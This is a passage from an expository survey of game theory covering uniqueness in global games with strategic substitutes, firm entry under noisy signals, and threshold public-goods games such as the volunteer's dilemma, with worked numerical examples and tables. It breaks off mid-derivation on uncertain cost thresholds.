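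Mason and Valentinyi's 2007 paper gives a general condition for uniqueness in games with finitely many players. The condition compares two numbers, φ₁ and φ₂. The first is the minimum rate at which a player's gain from a higher action rises with the player's own type. The second limits the effect of opponents' strategies, so that if no opponent moves a cutoff by more than a distance d, the gain changes by at most φ₂d. Mason and Valentinyi prove that if φ₂ < φ₁, the game has a unique equilibrium, and players with higher types take higher actions in it. A player's best cutoff then moves by at most φ₂d/φ₁, which is less than d, so best replies are a contraction.

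For the two firms with normal errors and δ = 1, φ₁ is 1 − 0.282/σ and φ₂ is 0.282/σ. The condition holds when σ exceeds 0.564, the same boundary as for dominance solvability. As the errors shrink, φ₁ falls because a firm learns more about its rival from its signal, and φ₂ rises because more of the rival's likely signals lie close to the cutoff.

When actions are complements, correlation between the players' private shocks can also help make the equilibrium unique. Ui (2001), in *Correlated Quantal Responses and Equilibrium Selection*, studies a two-player coordination game with private, normally distributed payoff shocks. In his example, a variance above 0.72 guarantees a unique equilibrium when the shocks are independent, but a variance above 0.04 is enough when their correlation is 0.9. Raising the correlation doesn't help identical players whose actions are substitutes.

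### Players with known differences

Very precise signals become useful again if everyone knows that one firm is slightly stronger. Suppose firm A still earns θ if it enters alone and θ − 1 if both enter, and firm B earns 0.1 less in either case. Each firm sees θ with an error of at most 0.04, so their signals never differ by more than 0.08. Every θ is equally likely beforehand, and both errors come from the same symmetric distribution.

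If both firms knew θ, any state between 0.1 and 1 would have two pure equilibria, one in which only A enters and one in which only B enters. With noisy signals, elimination leaves only the equilibrium in which A enters alone.

B stays out at signals below 0.1, since it would lose money even without competition. If A's signal is just above 0, A can be sure that B's is below 0.1, so A enters. When B's signal is a little above 0.1, the small profit B could make alone doesn't justify the risk that A enters, so B stays out then too. A can then safely enter at slightly higher signals.

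Could this reasoning stop partway? Suppose it has established only that A enters at signals between 0 and a, and that B stays out at signals below b. At signal a, A would have to be indifferent even if B entered at every signal above b, so

a = the chance that B's signal is above b, given that A's is a.

At signal b, B would have to be indifferent even if A entered only at signals between 0 and a, so

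b − 0.1 = the chance that A's signal is below a, given that B's is b.

These two chances are equal, because each is the chance that the firms' signals differ by more than b − a in the same direction, so b = a + 0.1. But the signals never differ by more than 0.08, so at signal a, A would be certain that B's signal is below b and that B will stay out. A would then strictly prefer to enter. We must therefore continue the reasoning until we have established that A enters at every positive signal. B's best reply is to enter only when its signal is above 1.1.

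| State | With θ known to both firms | With small errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Neither enters | Neither enters |
| 0 to 0.1 | A enters | A enters |
| 0.1 to 1 | A enters, or B enters, or both randomise | A enters |
| 1 to 1.1 | A enters | A enters |
| Above 1.1 | Both enter | Both enter |

(Very close to 0 and 1.1, the errors can still change a firm's decision.)

B's disadvantage can be arbitrarily small, as long as the largest difference between the signals is smaller. This selects the herculean equilibrium, whereas with independent private costs and steep best replies, equilibria in which the weaker firm enters more readily can also survive. The selection also requires the firms to agree on which of them is stronger. Otherwise, neither could be sure at low signals that the other would stay out, and the chain of reasoning would not start.

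In *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, Harrison (2003) proved a selection result for any number of players with two actions each. He assumed that the players can be ordered so that the ranges of states where each has a dominant action overlap in sequence. In the version he later published with Jara-Moroni (2021), the players' payoffs differ in commonly known ways, and a unique equilibrium remains as the noise vanishes. Each player has a different cutoff, and the payoff differences determine the order of the cutoffs.

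Harrison and Jara-Moroni (2015), in *A dominance solvable global game with strategic substitutes*, point out that earlier uniqueness proofs for these games did not work by eliminating dominated strategies, which makes the selected equilibrium less convincing. They give a condition under which a three-player game is dominance solvable.

Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2018), in *Monotone Global Games*, use a different argument, based on p-dominance, that also covers games with complements and games that mix complements and substitutes. P-dominance measures how confident a player must be that the others will play their parts in an equilibrium before he is willing to play his own. In the two-firm example, A enters if it thinks B will stay out with probability at least 1 − θ, and B stays out if it thinks A will enter with probability at least θ − 0.1. These two thresholds add up to 0.9 at every state.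 Because the sum is less than one, at least one firm must be confident enough to play its part when A's signal is at a, B's is at b, and the errors are small.

Hoffmann and Sabarwal's theorem applies to an equilibrium that satisfies a p-dominance condition throughout an interval of states. Somewhere in that interval, the equilibrium actions must also be dominant for all players but one, as staying out is for B at low states. If the signal errors are small enough, only that equilibrium survives elimination at every state in the interval. Earlier results for many players usually required dominant actions at both ends of the range of states.

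The p-dominance condition becomes harder to meet as the number of players grows. With uniform errors and a uniform prior, a player can be sure only that the probability that all N − 1 others have lower signals than his is at least 1/N. He must therefore be willing to play his part even if he is not very confident that everyone else will. Hoffmann and Sabarwal show that the condition is weaker if players think of their opponents in groups that share a signal. If a player treats all the others as a single group, the condition is no stricter than with two players.

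### When some company helps

Many markets and places are unattractive both when empty and when full. Karp, Lee and Mason (2003), in *A Global Game with Strategic Substitutes and Complements*, use the example of a bar. Someone who goes gets a payoff of θ + f(q), where θ is the quality of the music and q is the fraction of people who go. The function f starts at zero, rises at first and may fall later. Each person observes θ with an error uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, and staying at home gives a payoff of zero.

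If everyone uses the same cutoff, a person whose signal is exactly at the cutoff considers every attendance from 0 to 100% equally likely. The only possible cutoff is therefore minus the average value of f. For this to be an equilibrium, the errors must be large enough relative to the crowding. The condition reduces to

2ε ≥ (average of f between 0 and z) − f(1) for every z between 0 and 1.

Karp and colleagues consider f(q) = q − bq², where a larger b means more crowding. The cutoff equilibrium exists for all error sizes if b is at most 0.75. At b = 0.75, the bar is most enjoyable when two thirds of the people go, so a cutoff equilibrium can exist despite some crowding, even with very precise signals.

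With b = 1, a full bar is no better than an empty one, and the cutoff of −1/6 is an equilibrium only if ε is at least about 0.094. If ε is 0.02, for example, someone with a signal of −0.1 is far enough above the cutoff to know that everyone else will go. Since f(1) is zero, he expects a payoff of −0.1 from going, so he stays at home, although the cutoff strategy requires him to go.

When no cutoff equilibrium exists, any symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies must alternate between "islands" of signals at which people go and gaps at which they stay at home. If a full bar is worse than an empty one, no island is longer than 4ε, because someone in the middle of a longer one would know that everyone else was going and would stay at home. Islands also can't be far apart. If an island had no others nearby, people at its lower and upper edges would expect the same crowd, and they couldn't both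 be indifferent between going and staying at home, because the music is better at the upper edge.

Karp and colleagues also prove that people can't randomise so that they become steadily more likely to go as the signal improves. This differs from the staircase equilibrium for pure crowding. The first people to arrive make the bar more attractive, so at the lower end of the range where people randomise, a better signal means both better music and better company. To keep people indifferent, attendance at the crowded end has to fall as the music gets better.

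They then looked for equilibria numerically, using 50 to 60 evenly spaced states and signals at most one step away from the truth. Up to b = 0.75, they found only the cutoff equilibrium. Just above that, the only equilibrium they found had a single island. Above about 0.83, they found no pure equilibria but several mixed ones. There can therefore be several symmetric equilibria when entrants help each other at first, which doesn't happen under linear crowding with signals from a common source. But a grid this size is a rough approximation, and the paper doesn't prove that the continuous game has several equilibria.

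The proof that Karp and colleagues published in 2007 that an equilibrium exists has a gap. It relies on a fixed-point theorem that requires the set of strategies to be compact, which means, roughly, that finitely many strategies can approximate all the others as closely as one likes. The paper measures the distance between two strategies by the largest difference between them at any signal. In a comment on the paper, Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2014) show that the set is not compact under this measure, because for any finite list of strategies one can construct another that differs from each of them by a fixed amount at some signal. This does not show that any of these games lacks an equilibrium. A later version of the comment, *A Global Game with Strategic Substitutes and Complements: Note*, gives a different proof for a finite number of players.

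## Public goods that need a fixed number of contributors

Suppose a manager asks for exactly two people to represent the staff in their trade union. Everyone wants to be represented, but nobody wants the job. Since two volunteers are needed and a third adds nothing, volunteering helps only if exactly one colleague also volunteers. *Reciprocity and Participation Problem* uses this example to introduce a game that Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*.

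In the game, n players simultaneously decide whether to contribute. If at least k of them do, all n players receive a benefit of 1. Each contributor pays a cost c between 0 and 1, even if fewer than k players contribute. Suppose for now that everyone has the same cost and knows it.

In one kind of pure equilibrium, exactly k players contribute. None of them wants to stop, because the group would then lose the benefit, and nobody else wants to join, because the group already has it. If k is at least 2, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. With four players and two contributors needed, there are seven pure equilibria.

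### The pivot probability

A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 players contribute. If each of them contributes with probability p, the pivot probability is

π(p) = (n−1 choose k−1) p^(k−1) (1 − p)^(n−k).

A player gains from contributing if the pivot probability π(p) exceeds c. The slope of log π(p) is (k − 1)/p − (n − k)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below (k − 1)/(n − 1) and negative when p is above it. The pivot probability therefore rises to a single peak and then falls. At the peak, the expected number of other contributors is k − 1.

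Here are the pivot probabilities for a group of four:

| Others' contribution rate | One needed | Two needed | Three needed | Four needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

Contributions are strategic complements at rates below the peak and strategic substitutes at rates above it. They are substitutes at every rate if one contributor is enough, and complements at every rate if everyone has to contribute.

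### When one volunteer is enough

The case k = 1 is the volunteer's dilemma, which Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985. The pivot probability is (1 − p)^(n−1), which falls steadily from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 1. It therefore equals c exactly once, so there is only one symmetric equilibrium.

It stays unique if players have independent private costs. When everyone volunteers at costs below x, the cutoff solves

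x = (1 − F(x))^(n−1),

where F(x) is again the probability of a cost of at most x. The left side rises with x and the right side never does, so they can be equal only once, as in the entry game.

Private costs change the effect of group size. In the table, the known cost is 0.5, and the private costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average is also 0.5.

| Group size | Nobody volunteers, known cost | Nobody volunteers, private costs |
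|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 44% | 19% |
| 20 | 48% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | 3% |

When costs are known, the chance that nobody volunteers rises with group size, a pattern that Goeree, Holt and Smith call surprising in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*. Private costs reverse it. In both columns, the chance that nobody volunteers is x^(n/(n−1)), where x is the cost at which a player is indifferent. With a known cost, x stays at 0.5. With private costs, x falls as the group grows, because a large group almost certainly includes someone with a very low cost. If the lowest possible cost were 0.3 instead of 0, the chance that nobody volunteers would approach 30% in large groups.

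If two players have different costs that both of them know, the player with the higher cost volunteers more often in the mixed equilibrium, because each has to volunteer just often enough to make the other indifferent. With costs of 0.2 and 0.4, the first player volunteers 60% of the time and the second 80%. Bolle (2014), in *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games*, notes that the pattern reverses when both players have to contribute. The first then contributes 40% of the time and the second 20%.

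### When two or more contributors are needed

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, count the symmetric equilibria when the cost is known and k is at least 2 but less than n. No one contributing is always an equilibrium, because a single contribution would be wasted. Everyone contributing is never an equilibrium, because each player could stop without losing the benefit. In any other symmetric equilibrium, players are indifferent between contributing and not contributing, so π(p) = c.

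The number of solutions depends on the height of the peak. If c is above it, the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. If c is below it, π(p) equals c once on the way up and once on the way down, which makes three symmetric equilibria. (If c exactly equals the peak, there are two.)

With four players and two contributors needed, π(p) = 3p(1 − p)², which peaks at 0.44 when p = 1/3. At a cost of 0.2, there are three symmetric equilibria:

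| Contribution rate | Chance of success | Expected payoff | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | Yes |
| 0.08 | 3% | 0.02 | No |
| 0.69 | 91% | 0.77 | Yes |

At 0.08, contributions are complements. If the others contribute slightly more often, a player is more likely to be pivotal and wants to contribute too, which moves the group further from the equilibrium. At 0.69, contributions are substitutes, so the same change gives a player less reason to contribute and moves the group back. Zero is stable because a player is almost never pivotal when the others almost never contribute.

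A group can therefore get stuck at zero even though everyone would be better off at 0.69. The contribution rate of 0.08 is roughly the critical mass. If players expect a lower rate, they contribute less, and if they expect a somewhat higher one, they contribute more.

There are also asymmetric equilibria. In the six pure ones with two contributors, each contributor gets 0.8 and each of the others gets 1. In another, one player always contributes and the other three face a volunteer's dilemma, in which each contributes 55% of the time. Nöldeke and Peña set these equilibria aside because they assume that players cannot assign roles. They point out that this assumption fails if the same group meets repeatedly.

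Requiring more contributors than the project needs can help. Bolle compares any equilibrium in which players randomise with the one in which everyone has to contribute and does. When everyone contributes, each player gets 1 − c for certain. A player who randomises can't do better, because he is willing to contribute and contributing never gives him more than 1 − c. In the example, the four players each get 0.77 when two contributors are enough and would get 0.8 if all four had to contribute and did. But when everyone is required, nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, so the rule helps only if players expect each other to contribute.

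### Larger groups

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups are worse at serving their common interests. Nöldeke and Peña prove a version of this for a fixed k of at least 2 and a known cost. In the best symmetric equilibrium, the contribution rate, the chance of success and the expected payoff all fall as the group grows. With two contributors needed and a cost of 0.2, the numbers are:

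| Group size | Contribution rate | Chance of success | Expected payoff | Expected contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 96% | 0.79 | 2.66 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 91% | 0.77 | 2.76 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 79% | 0.74 | 2.67 |
| Very large | Near 0 | 72% | 0.72 | 2.54 |

Palfrey and Rosenthal observed that mixed equilibria "disappear" in large groups. The last row shows that this is true in the sense that each player's contribution rate goes to zero. The expected number of contributors doesn't, and the group still succeeds 72% of the time.

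At higher costs, the group can fail completely. The maximum pivot probability falls as the group grows, and once it is below c, nobody contributes in any symmetric equilibrium. When two contributors are needed and the cost is 0.4, a group of seven can succeed 37% of the time, but a group of eight never succeeds. In an example from Nöldeke and Peña, where six contributors are needed and the cost is 0.2, the largest group that can succeed has 22 members.

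At low costs, larger groups have more contributors on average but succeed less often. When two contributors are needed and the cost is 0.05, a group of four averages 3.4 contributors and succeeds 99% of the time. A very large group averages 4.5 but succeeds 94% of the time, because the number of contributors varies more. Nöldeke and Peña show that, in large groups, the expected number of contributors rises with group size when the cost is below a critical level, about 0.11 here. Hindriks and Pancs had earlier concluded that it always falls, but they used a Poisson approximation to the binomial probabilities, and its small error reversed the result.

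### Independent private costs

Suppose now that each player knows only his own cost and that the costs are independent. A player's chance of being pivotal doesn't depend on his own cost, so every best reply is a cutoff strategy. The symmetric cutoff solves

x = π(F(x)).

In the entry game and the volunteer's dilemma, the right side of the corresponding equation never rises. Here it rises and then falls, so the equation can have several solutions. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) point out in *Organizing for Collective Action* that zero is always a solution when costs start at zero and at least two contributors are needed.

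Take four players with two contributors needed, and let costs be spread evenly between a and a + 1. If a share p of players contributes, the cutoff is a + p, so p must satisfy

3p(1 − p)² = a + p,

or p must be zero and a must not be negative. The highest value of 3p(1 − p)² − p is about 0.18, so when a is above that, nobody contributes.

| Costs spread evenly between | Share contributing in each symmetric equilibrium | Best chance of success |
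|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.9 | 0.49 | 67% |
| 0 and 1 | 0 or 0.42 | 56% |
| 0.1 and 1.1 | 0, 0.06 or 0.34 | 43% |
| 0.2 and 1.2 | 0 | 0% |

In the third row, the middle equilibrium is again unstable and the other two are stable. In the second row, zero is unstable because if a small share p of players contributes, a player is pivotal with probability almost 3p, so a share of almost 3p wants to contribute.

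The negative costs in the first row belong to people who like contributing for its own sake. In *Private incentives in social dilemmas* (1988), Palfrey and Rosenthal analyse players with such private altruistic motives. In the example, one player in ten contributes regardless of what the others do. That makes the others more likely to be pivotal, so the equilibrium with no contributions disappears and only one symmetric equilibrium remains.

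A few altruists may not be enough to get others to contribute. Suppose 1% of people like contributing and everyone else has a cost between 0.1 and 1.1. If only the altruists contribute, a player is pivotal 3% of the time, which is too rare to make contributing worthwhile even at a cost of 0.1.

### When private costs make the equilibrium unique

There is only one symmetric cutoff if the right side of the cutoff equation always rises by less than one for one, that is, if

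π′(F(x)) · f(x) < 1 at every x,

where f is the density of the costs and π′ is the slope of the pivot probability. With four players and two contributors needed, π′ is never more than 3, so a density below 1/3 everywhere is enough. For example, costs could be spread evenly over a range wider than 3.

When everyone in the group has a positive cost, nobody contributing is always an equilibrium, so if the equilibrium is unique, nobody contributes. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 4. If a share p of players contributed, a player would be pivotal with probability at most 3p, and at most three quarters of p would have costs below that. The share willing to contribute would therefore be smaller than p unless p is zero, so even someone with a cost close to zero stays out.

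The slope condition limits only how fast the pivot probability rises. Where the pivot probability falls, a steep slope can't create another symmetric equilibrium, but it can allow asymmetric ones, as in the entry game.

With costs between 0.1 and 1.1, though, there are no asymmetric equilibria. Suppose two of the four players had different cutoffs. The one with the higher cutoff would have to be pivotal more often. Both face the same other two players, so their pivot probabilities differ only because each also faces the other. That difference is smaller than the difference between their contribution rates, unless exactly one of the other two players is certain to contribute. No player is certain to contribute, because a cost can exceed the benefit of 1. But with costs spread over a range of length one, two players' contribution rates can't differ by more than their cutoffs do. The cutoffs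 must therefore be equal, so the three symmetric equilibria in the table are the only equilibria.

With costs between 0 and 1, the argument fails because a player who is sure to be pivotal contributes at every possible cost. Two players can then always contribute while the other two never do.

### Private costs in larger groups

When costs can be arbitrarily close to zero, larger groups can succeed more often because, as in the volunteer's dilemma, they probably include enough people with very low costs. With two contributors needed and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a group of four succeeds 56% of the time in its best symmetric equilibrium, a group of ten 73% and a group of a hundred 95%. Nöldeke and Peña therefore see little hope of extending their results to private costs. They cite Johnson's model of the volunteer's dilemma with private costs and benefits, in which expected payoffs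 always rise with group size but the chance of success can rise or fall.

A larger group may also need more contributors. Battaglini and Palfrey ask how fast the required number m can grow with the group size n before the group fails to provide the good. They assume that costs can be arbitrarily close to zero and consider the best symmetric equilibrium. The chance of success approaches one if m grows more slowly than n^(2/3), but if m grows faster, nobody contributes once the group is large enough.

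The exponent 2/3 comes from comparing the share of members who must contribute, m/n, with the share who are willing to. When about m people are expected to contribute, the chance that one more contribution is decisive is at most proportional to 1/√m. The cost cutoff for contributing can't exceed the benefit times this chance, and when the cutoff is low, the share of members with costs below it is proportional to the cutoff. The group can therefore succeed only if m/n is at most a constant times 1/√m, so m can grow no faster than n^(2/3). A threshold of √n meets this condition, but a threshold of 1% of members fails it once the group is large enough.

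Groups can do better if someone asks for volunteers first. Battaglini and Palfrey study an organisation that asks who is willing to act, does nothing if fewer than m people come forward, and otherwise picks exactly m of them at random. Those it picks know their contribution is decisive, so nobody contributes to a project that fails. In the example with four players and costs between 0.1 and 1.1, there is an equilibrium in which 48% of players come forward and the group succeeds 65% of the time, compared with 43% at best without the organisation. If m grows faster than n^(2/3), the chance of success still falls towards zero as the group grows, but it does so gradually instead of reaching zero at a finite size.

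### Why harder projects can succeed more often

Requiring more contributors makes a project harder to complete, but it also makes each person less able to rely on the others. *The Difficulty of Easy Projects* (Dziuda, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2021) shows that the second effect outweighs the first for sufficiently valuable projects under standard cost distributions. With a benefit of B, the cutoff equation becomes x = B·π(F(x)). The table gives the chance of success in the best symmetric equilibrium for four players with costs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

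| Contributors needed | Benefit 0.5 | Benefit 2 | Benefit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 88% | 97.6% |
| 2 | 16% | 81% | 97.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 80% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Projects that need fewer contributors are more likely to succeed when the benefit is low, but less likely when it is 10. A government grant that replaces one contributor could therefore make a valuable project less likely to succeed. In the middle column, lowering the requirement from four contributors to three reduces the chance of success from 100% to 80%.

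The reversal also depends on the distribution of costs. Dziuda and colleagues prove it for costs with an upper limit and for unbounded costs when very high ones are rare enough. If very high costs are so common that the distribution has a fatter tail than the Cauchy distribution, easier projects are more likely to succeed even when they are very valuable.

The table's figures also apply only if the group reaches its best equilibrium. Nobody contributing is a stable equilibrium at all three benefit levels when three or four contributors are needed, but an unstable one when two are needed. A project that needs more contributors may therefore have a better outcome at its best equilibrium but also a greater risk that nobody contributes.

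### When costs are correlated

People's costs of contributing often have a common part. For instance, joining a strike is riskier for everyone if the employer is likely to retaliate. In *Private provision of discrete public goods* (2019), Shingo Yamazaki studies costs that are the sum of a common part, which nobody observes separately, and an independent individual part.

A player with a low cost infers that the others probably have low costs too, as with noisy signals in the entry game. If enough of them are likely to contribute, his contribution is less likely to matter, so a cutoff equilibrium may not exist.

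In the earlier example with four players, two contributors needed and a benefit of 1, suppose players consider every value of the common part equally likely beforehand, and the individual parts are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If everyone uses the cutoff x, a player whose cost is exactly x thinks each of the others is equally likely to be above or below it. His pivot probability is 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, which is therefore the only possible symmetric cutoff.

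If σ is 0.1, this cutoff isn't an equilibrium.

| Own cost | Chance that each other player contributes | Pivot probability | Cutoff strategy | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 89% | 0.03 | Contribute | Don't contribute |
| 0.40 | 43% | 0.42 | Don't contribute | Contribute |
| 0.50 | 19% | 0.37 | Don't contribute | Don't contribute |

For a cutoff to be a best reply, the pivot probability must equal the player's own cost at only one cost level. Yamazaki shows that this holds if the pivot probability, as a function of the player's own cost, has a slope below one wherever the two are equal. A slope below one everywhere is also sufficient and is simpler to check. In the example, this simpler condition holds when σ is above about 0.26, but the cutoff equilibrium exists down to about 0.25.

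Correlation between costs can prevent a cutoff equilibrium only where contributions are substitutes. A player with a higher cost expects the others to contribute less often. This makes him more likely to be pivotal only if their contribution rate is above the rate at which he is most likely to be pivotal. Below that rate, it makes him less likely to be pivotal, which reinforces the cutoff. If the good requires everyone to contribute, correlation never prevents a cutoff equilibrium. Yamazaki also finds that a cutoff equilibrium always exists when the average cost is expected to be very high or very low.

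Uniqueness depends on a different slope, because moving from one symmetric equilibrium to another changes everyone's cutoff at once. With independent costs, raising the common cutoff raises the contribution rate that a player at the cutoff expects from near zero to near one. His probability of being pivotal therefore rises to a peak and then falls, which allows several equilibria. When players know nothing about the common part of costs, a player at the cutoff always expects each of the others to contribute with probability one half, so only one cutoff can be a symmetric equilibrium. Correlation can therefore eliminate extra equilibria, as it does in global games with strategic complements. In this example, independent normal costs guarantee a unique symmetric cutoff at every average cost only if σ is at least 0.34, whereas a σ of about 0.25 is enough when the common part is unknown.

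Players may also disagree about how costs are distributed. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) analyses a two-player game with such disagreement in which one contribution is enough. If the probability each player assigns to the other not contributing rises less than one for one with his own cost, every best reply is a cutoff strategy and a cutoff equilibrium exists.

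When no cutoff equilibrium exists, there may be an equilibrium in which players contribute if their costs fall in one of several separate ranges. Yamazaki studies such strategies, which have several critical cost levels. The two-player volunteer's dilemma is a simple case because it is the same as the two-firm entry game with noisy signals, except that low costs replace good signals. So when σ is 0.2, players volunteer only at costs below 0.34 or between 0.50 and 0.66.

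## Contributions of any size, refunds and uncertain thresholds

People who contribute money instead of time can usually choose how much to give, not just whether to contribute. Suppose two neighbours want to resurface the lane they share, at a cost of c. Each privately knows what the work is worth to him and offers an amount without knowing the other's offer. The work goes ahead if the two offers add up to at least c, and the builder keeps any excess.

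If the total falls short, the money may or may not come back. Menezes, Monteiro and Temimi (2001), in *Private provision of discrete public goods with incomplete information*, compare the two cases. In a contribution game, the neighbours lose what they gave. In a subscription game, they get it back. If P(x) is the probability that the other neighbour gives at least c − x, someone with value v who gives x expects

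v·P(x) − x in the contribution game, and (v − x)·P(x) in the subscription game.

### What a refund changes

In one example, the work costs 1.25 and is worth either 0 or 1 to each of the two neighbours, with equal chance. With refunds, there is an equilibrium in which a neighbour with value 1 pledges half the cost, 0.625. He gains 0.375 if the other does the same, so his expected gain is about 0.19. Without refunds, he would pay 0.625 for an even chance of getting work worth 1 to him, and would lose 0.125 on average.

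The same problem arises when values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the cost is between 1 and 2. Nobody sensibly gives more than the work is worth to him, so a gift of x can succeed only if the other's value is at least c − x. The chance of that is at most 1 − c + x, provided x is at least c − 1 (a smaller gift never succeeds). The giver's expected payoff is therefore at most

v(1 − c + x) − x = −v(c − 1) − x(1 − v),

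which is negative for any positive v. Without refunds, the only equilibrium is for both to give nothing. The working-paper version, *Discrete Public Goods with Incomplete Information* (1998), proves this for every distribution in which low values are at least as common as under the uniform one, in the sense that F(z) ≥ z.

If high values are common enough, people may give even without refunds. In an example from the same paper, F(v) = v¹³, so the average value is 0.93, and the cost is 1.5. If the other neighbour gives 0.75 with probability q, giving 0.75 is worthwhile for anyone with a value above 0.75/q. Two values of q are consistent with this rule, about 0.89 and 0.96. The contribution game therefore has at least three symmetric equilibria, including the one in which nobody gives.

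Refunds may matter less in practice. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025, *No Refund, No Problem*) found that automatic refunds raised average contributions only weakly in an experiment that combined a threshold with a linear public good.

### Why a known cost allows many equilibria

Refunds remove the risk of paying for nothing, but they don't make the equilibrium unique. With a cost of 1.25 and uniform values, nobody pledging is still an equilibrium, because neither neighbour would pay the whole cost alone. In another equilibrium, each neighbour pledges 0.625 whenever the work is worth at least that much to them.

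Raising a pledge is worthwhile only if the increase might complete the sum. If the other neighbour pledges either 0 or 0.625, raising a pledge from 0.3 to 0.5 never completes the sum, and raising one from 0.625 to 0.7 only costs more. Each neighbour therefore does best to pledge 0 or 0.625 as well. For the same reason, unequal pledges can form an equilibrium, such as one in which one neighbour pledges 0.5 and the other 0.75, each only when his value is high enough. There is a continuum of these asymmetric equilibria.

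Pledges can also rise smoothly with value. Suppose the other neighbour pledges a + bv when his value is v. A pledge of x then succeeds if his value is at least (1.25 − x − a)/b, which has probability

P(x) = (x + a + b − 1.25)/b.

The expected payoff (v − x)·P(x) is a parabola in x that equals zero at x = v and at x = 1.25 − a − b. The best pledge is halfway between:

x = v/2 + (1.25 − a − b)/2.

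For both neighbours to use the same rule, b must be 1/2 and a must equal (0.75 − a)/2, so a = 0.25. Each neighbour pledges 0.25 + v/2 if his value v is at least 0.5. Below that, this pledge would exceed his value, so he pledges nothing. A pledge under 0.5 could never complete the sum anyway, because the other neighbour pledges at most 0.75.

For any cost c between 1 and 2, Menezes and colleagues find the corresponding rule (2c − 1)/6 + v/2, which applies to values v of at least (2c − 1)/3.

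The work is worth its cost when the two values total at least 1.25, which happens 28% of the time. In each of these three symmetric equilibria, the work sometimes goes undone even though it is worth its cost.

| Symmetric equilibrium, cost 1.25 | Work goes ahead | Share of worthwhile cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pledges | 0% | 0% |
| Pledge 0.625 at values of at least 0.625 | 14% | 50% |
| Pledge 0.25 + v/2 at values of at least 0.5 | 12.5% | 44% |

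The last figure is four ninths at every cost between 1 and 2. The 1998 paper gives two thirds, but its calculation includes cases in which one neighbour pledges nothing.

### The dispute over continuous equilibria

In *Efficient Equilibria in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism with Private Information*, Laussel and Palfrey (2003) sorted the equilibria of the two-player subscription game into step-function, regular and semi-regular families. They asked which equilibria were interim incentive efficient, meaning that no other voluntary scheme that respects people's private information could help someone, at some value, without hurting anyone else. For uniformly distributed values, they reported efficient regular equilibria when the cost was high enough and efficient semi-regular ones when it was low enough. Step-function equilibria, such as the one with equal shares, were inefficient.

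Barbieri and Malueg (2008), in *Private Provision of a Discrete Public Good*, showed that the semi-regular equilibria don't exist, which undermines the efficiency result for low costs. They also found continuous equilibria that earlier work had missed. In these equilibria, pledges rise with the contributor's value for the good and then stay flat at a maximum that need not equal the whole cost.

For example, suppose values are uniform between 0.5 and 1 and the cost is 0.8. A formula in Barbieri and Malueg's *Profit-Maximizing Sale of a Discrete Public Good* (2008) gives a symmetric equilibrium in which someone with value v pledges 0.1 + v/2 if v is at most 0.7, and 0.45 if v is higher. The lowest pledge is 0.35, so a pledge of 0.45 already ensures that the work goes ahead, and no one has a reason to offer more. At least two other symmetric equilibria exist at the same cost.

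| Symmetric equilibrium, cost 0.8 | Work goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Everyone pledges 0.4 | 100% |
| Pledge 0.1 + v/2, but never more than 0.45 | 92% |
| Pledge the whole 0.8 at values above 0.93, otherwise nothing | 26% |

Part of the original efficiency result still holds after the correction. With values uniform between 0 and 1, efficient equilibria exist when the cost is above 1, but Barbieri and Malueg report that none exist when it is below 1. In that case, an efficient equilibrium would need a flat section at the top, and they prove that a continuous equilibrium can't have one if values start at zero.

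Barbieri and Malueg show that, when the seller can choose how much to demand, the linear rule can also give the seller the highest expected profit of any voluntary scheme. In the uniform example with a true cost of 1.25, the seller would demand about 1.44, and the work would go ahead only 7% of the time.

### How an uncertain cost removes equilibria

The neighbours may have to pledge before they know the cost. Nitzan and Romano (1990) studied this problem with known values in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*. They found that often only one equilibrium cannot be improved on for everyone by another equilibrium, and that it often provides too little.

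A small example shows both effects. Two neighbours each value the work at 1, and their pledges are refunded if it doesn't go ahead. If the cost is known to be 1.5, any two pledges that add up to 1.5, with neither above 1, form an equilibrium, and the work goes ahead in each of these equilibria. Now suppose the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. A neighbour whose partner pledges y chooses x to maximise (1 − x)(x + y − 1), so the best pledge is 1 − y/2. The only pure equilibria are for both to pledge 2/3 and for both to pledge nothing. Even when both pledge 2/3, the work goes ahead only a third of the time, although its cost never exceeds the neighbours' combined value of 2.

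When the cost is known, the last dollar needed to cover it determines whether the project goes ahead, and further dollars have no effect. With an uncertain cost, each extra dollar makes the project slightly more likely, so an exact split of the cost is no longer an equilibrium.

Barbieri and Malueg (2009), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game* (published in 2010), add private values. Players draw their values independently, but not necessarily from the same distribution. There is an equilibrium in which pledges rise with value for any continuous distribution of the cost. With two players, it is the only equilibrium if costs start at zero, higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, and the highest possible cost is large enough. They prove uniqueness with another contraction argument, showing that if one player raises his pledge by some amount at every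 value, the other lowers his by less.

### The uniform case

Let S be the total that the others pledge, H(z) the probability that the cost is at most z, and h its density. A player expects (v − x)·E[H(x + S)], so his best positive pledge satisfies

(v − x)·E[h(x + S)] = E[H(x + S)].

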